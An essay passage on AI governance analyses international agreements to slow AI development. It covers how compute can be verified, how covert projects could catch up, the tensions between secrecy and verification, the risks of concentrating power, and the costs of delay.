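A company that slows down wants to know that its rivals have slowed down too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that everyone is following the same rules at the same time.

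Inspections have to be frequent when leads are short. Suppose members agree to move at half speed, but one secretly continues at full speed. It gains half a month of ordinary progress every month, so it catches up with a leader two months ahead in four months. Inspectors who visit every three months would detect it after it had gained at most a month and a half, while annual visits could come long after it had caught up.

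Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Large data centres need a lot of electricity, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Chips could report their location or record how much work they do, and inspectors could visit the data centres. If a country expels the inspectors, the others can threaten to cut off its supply of chips or to attack its data centres. Carlsmith mentions that an agreement could require members to build their data centres in places vulnerable to attack. This might deter cheating, but a false accusation could start a war.

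Algorithms are much harder to control, because a small group can improve them in secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14. If the leader stops completely and a covert project has a share c of its compute, the project catches up after

months = (halving time) × log₂(1/c)

| Covert project's compute | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
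|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 47 months | 27 months | 17 months |
| 1% of the leader's | 93 months | 53 months | 33 months |

A covert project would probably be slower than this because it would have fewer chips for experiments and fewer published ideas to use, though AI that automates research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, but he is much less confident that it could do so for decades.

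Because of the same trend, a compute limit has to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years, at the central estimate, to keep the same capability out of reach. More and more companies and countries would then have enough chips to need supervision. An agreement could offer them access to AI's benefits if they join and deny them advanced chips if they refuse.

### How secrecy affects verification

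Secrecy makes an agreement last longer by keeping better algorithms from covert projects and other outsiders. In the opening example, A, B and C no longer have time for eight months of safety work if a leak cuts D's delay from nine months to four.

But members also have to prove to each other that they are keeping the agreement. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know whether its commitments about competitors apply. If a rival hides its progress and safeguards, a company willing to match its precautions can't tell what they are.

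Within one country, companies can keep their methods secret from each other while still showing them to a regulator. This is much harder between hostile countries. Carlsmith gives the example of an international body that needs to examine an American project's secret methods before approving its next stage. If some of the body's staff might be working for China, the US will expect the methods to leak, and any covert Chinese project could use them. The US could share everything openly, but that would give up its lead in algorithms.

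This verification problem is smaller for a simple limit on compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without reading any code. It is largest when a more flexible agreement allows development to continue, because inspectors need far more information to judge whether a system is safe than to check that a data centre is idle.

An agreement can also reduce the need for secrecy. Anthropic says that developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't have to guard their models' parameters from one another. According to Sharma, Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. The reviewers would be experts with a strong incentive to find faults, but they would also learn early what a rival's model can do.

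### Losing ground to China

Bessent's objection is reasonable if the US slows down alone for long enough to lose its lead. It is weaker against a short slowdown, which the US could end before China caught up. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

It also assumes that China would never agree to slow down. Carlsmith points out that a government unconvinced by the dangers of misaligned AI might still want an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that other countries may take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat, so the US might become safer by showing that it won't use AI to threaten their survival.

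Trying to widen the US lead makes it harder to persuade China to accept restraint. Cutting off China's chip supply gives American companies more time if talks fail, but it also gives Chinese leaders a reason to think the talks are meant to keep them behind.

Carlsmith still takes seriously the danger that an agreement could give an authoritarian government time to catch up, and perhaps the secrets it needs to do so. He thinks some people who work on AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

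### Lasting concentration of power

Carlsmith worries most that an agreement could concentrate power. A national regulator needn't control the technology it approves. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. But no comparable neutral authority exists between countries, so restraint could depend on a single international AI project or on one country powerful enough to enforce the rules on everyone else. Searching the world for secret research on algorithms would also require frightening surveillance.

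An agreement could reduce these dangers by dividing oversight between several bodies, requiring them to publish their decisions, and expiring unless members renew it. A race could also leave one company or government with enormous power, and a slowdown would give others time to prepare for that. These are good reasons to prefer limited agreements, but the people in charge of one might never give up their authority.

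### The cost of waiting

A pause also delays any benefits of advanced AI, such as preventing deaths. Carlsmith puts the yearly death rate at about 0.75%. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent.

If superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if the reduction in AI risk outweighs the expected harm from those dangers during that year. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20%, and safety research reduces it by three percentage points in the first year, one in the second and half a point in the third. Someone who counts only people alive today should stop waiting after about two years, because another year of deaths would outweigh a half-point reduction in risk. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term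 survival should wait at least three years.

Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if everyone could coordinate perfectly. He rejects waiting for near-certain safety, because once research stops reducing the risk by much, waiting only prolongs the other dangers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much more pessimistic about the default course of AI development, but it also gives priority to building the ability to halt development, so that governments can do so if they find the political will.
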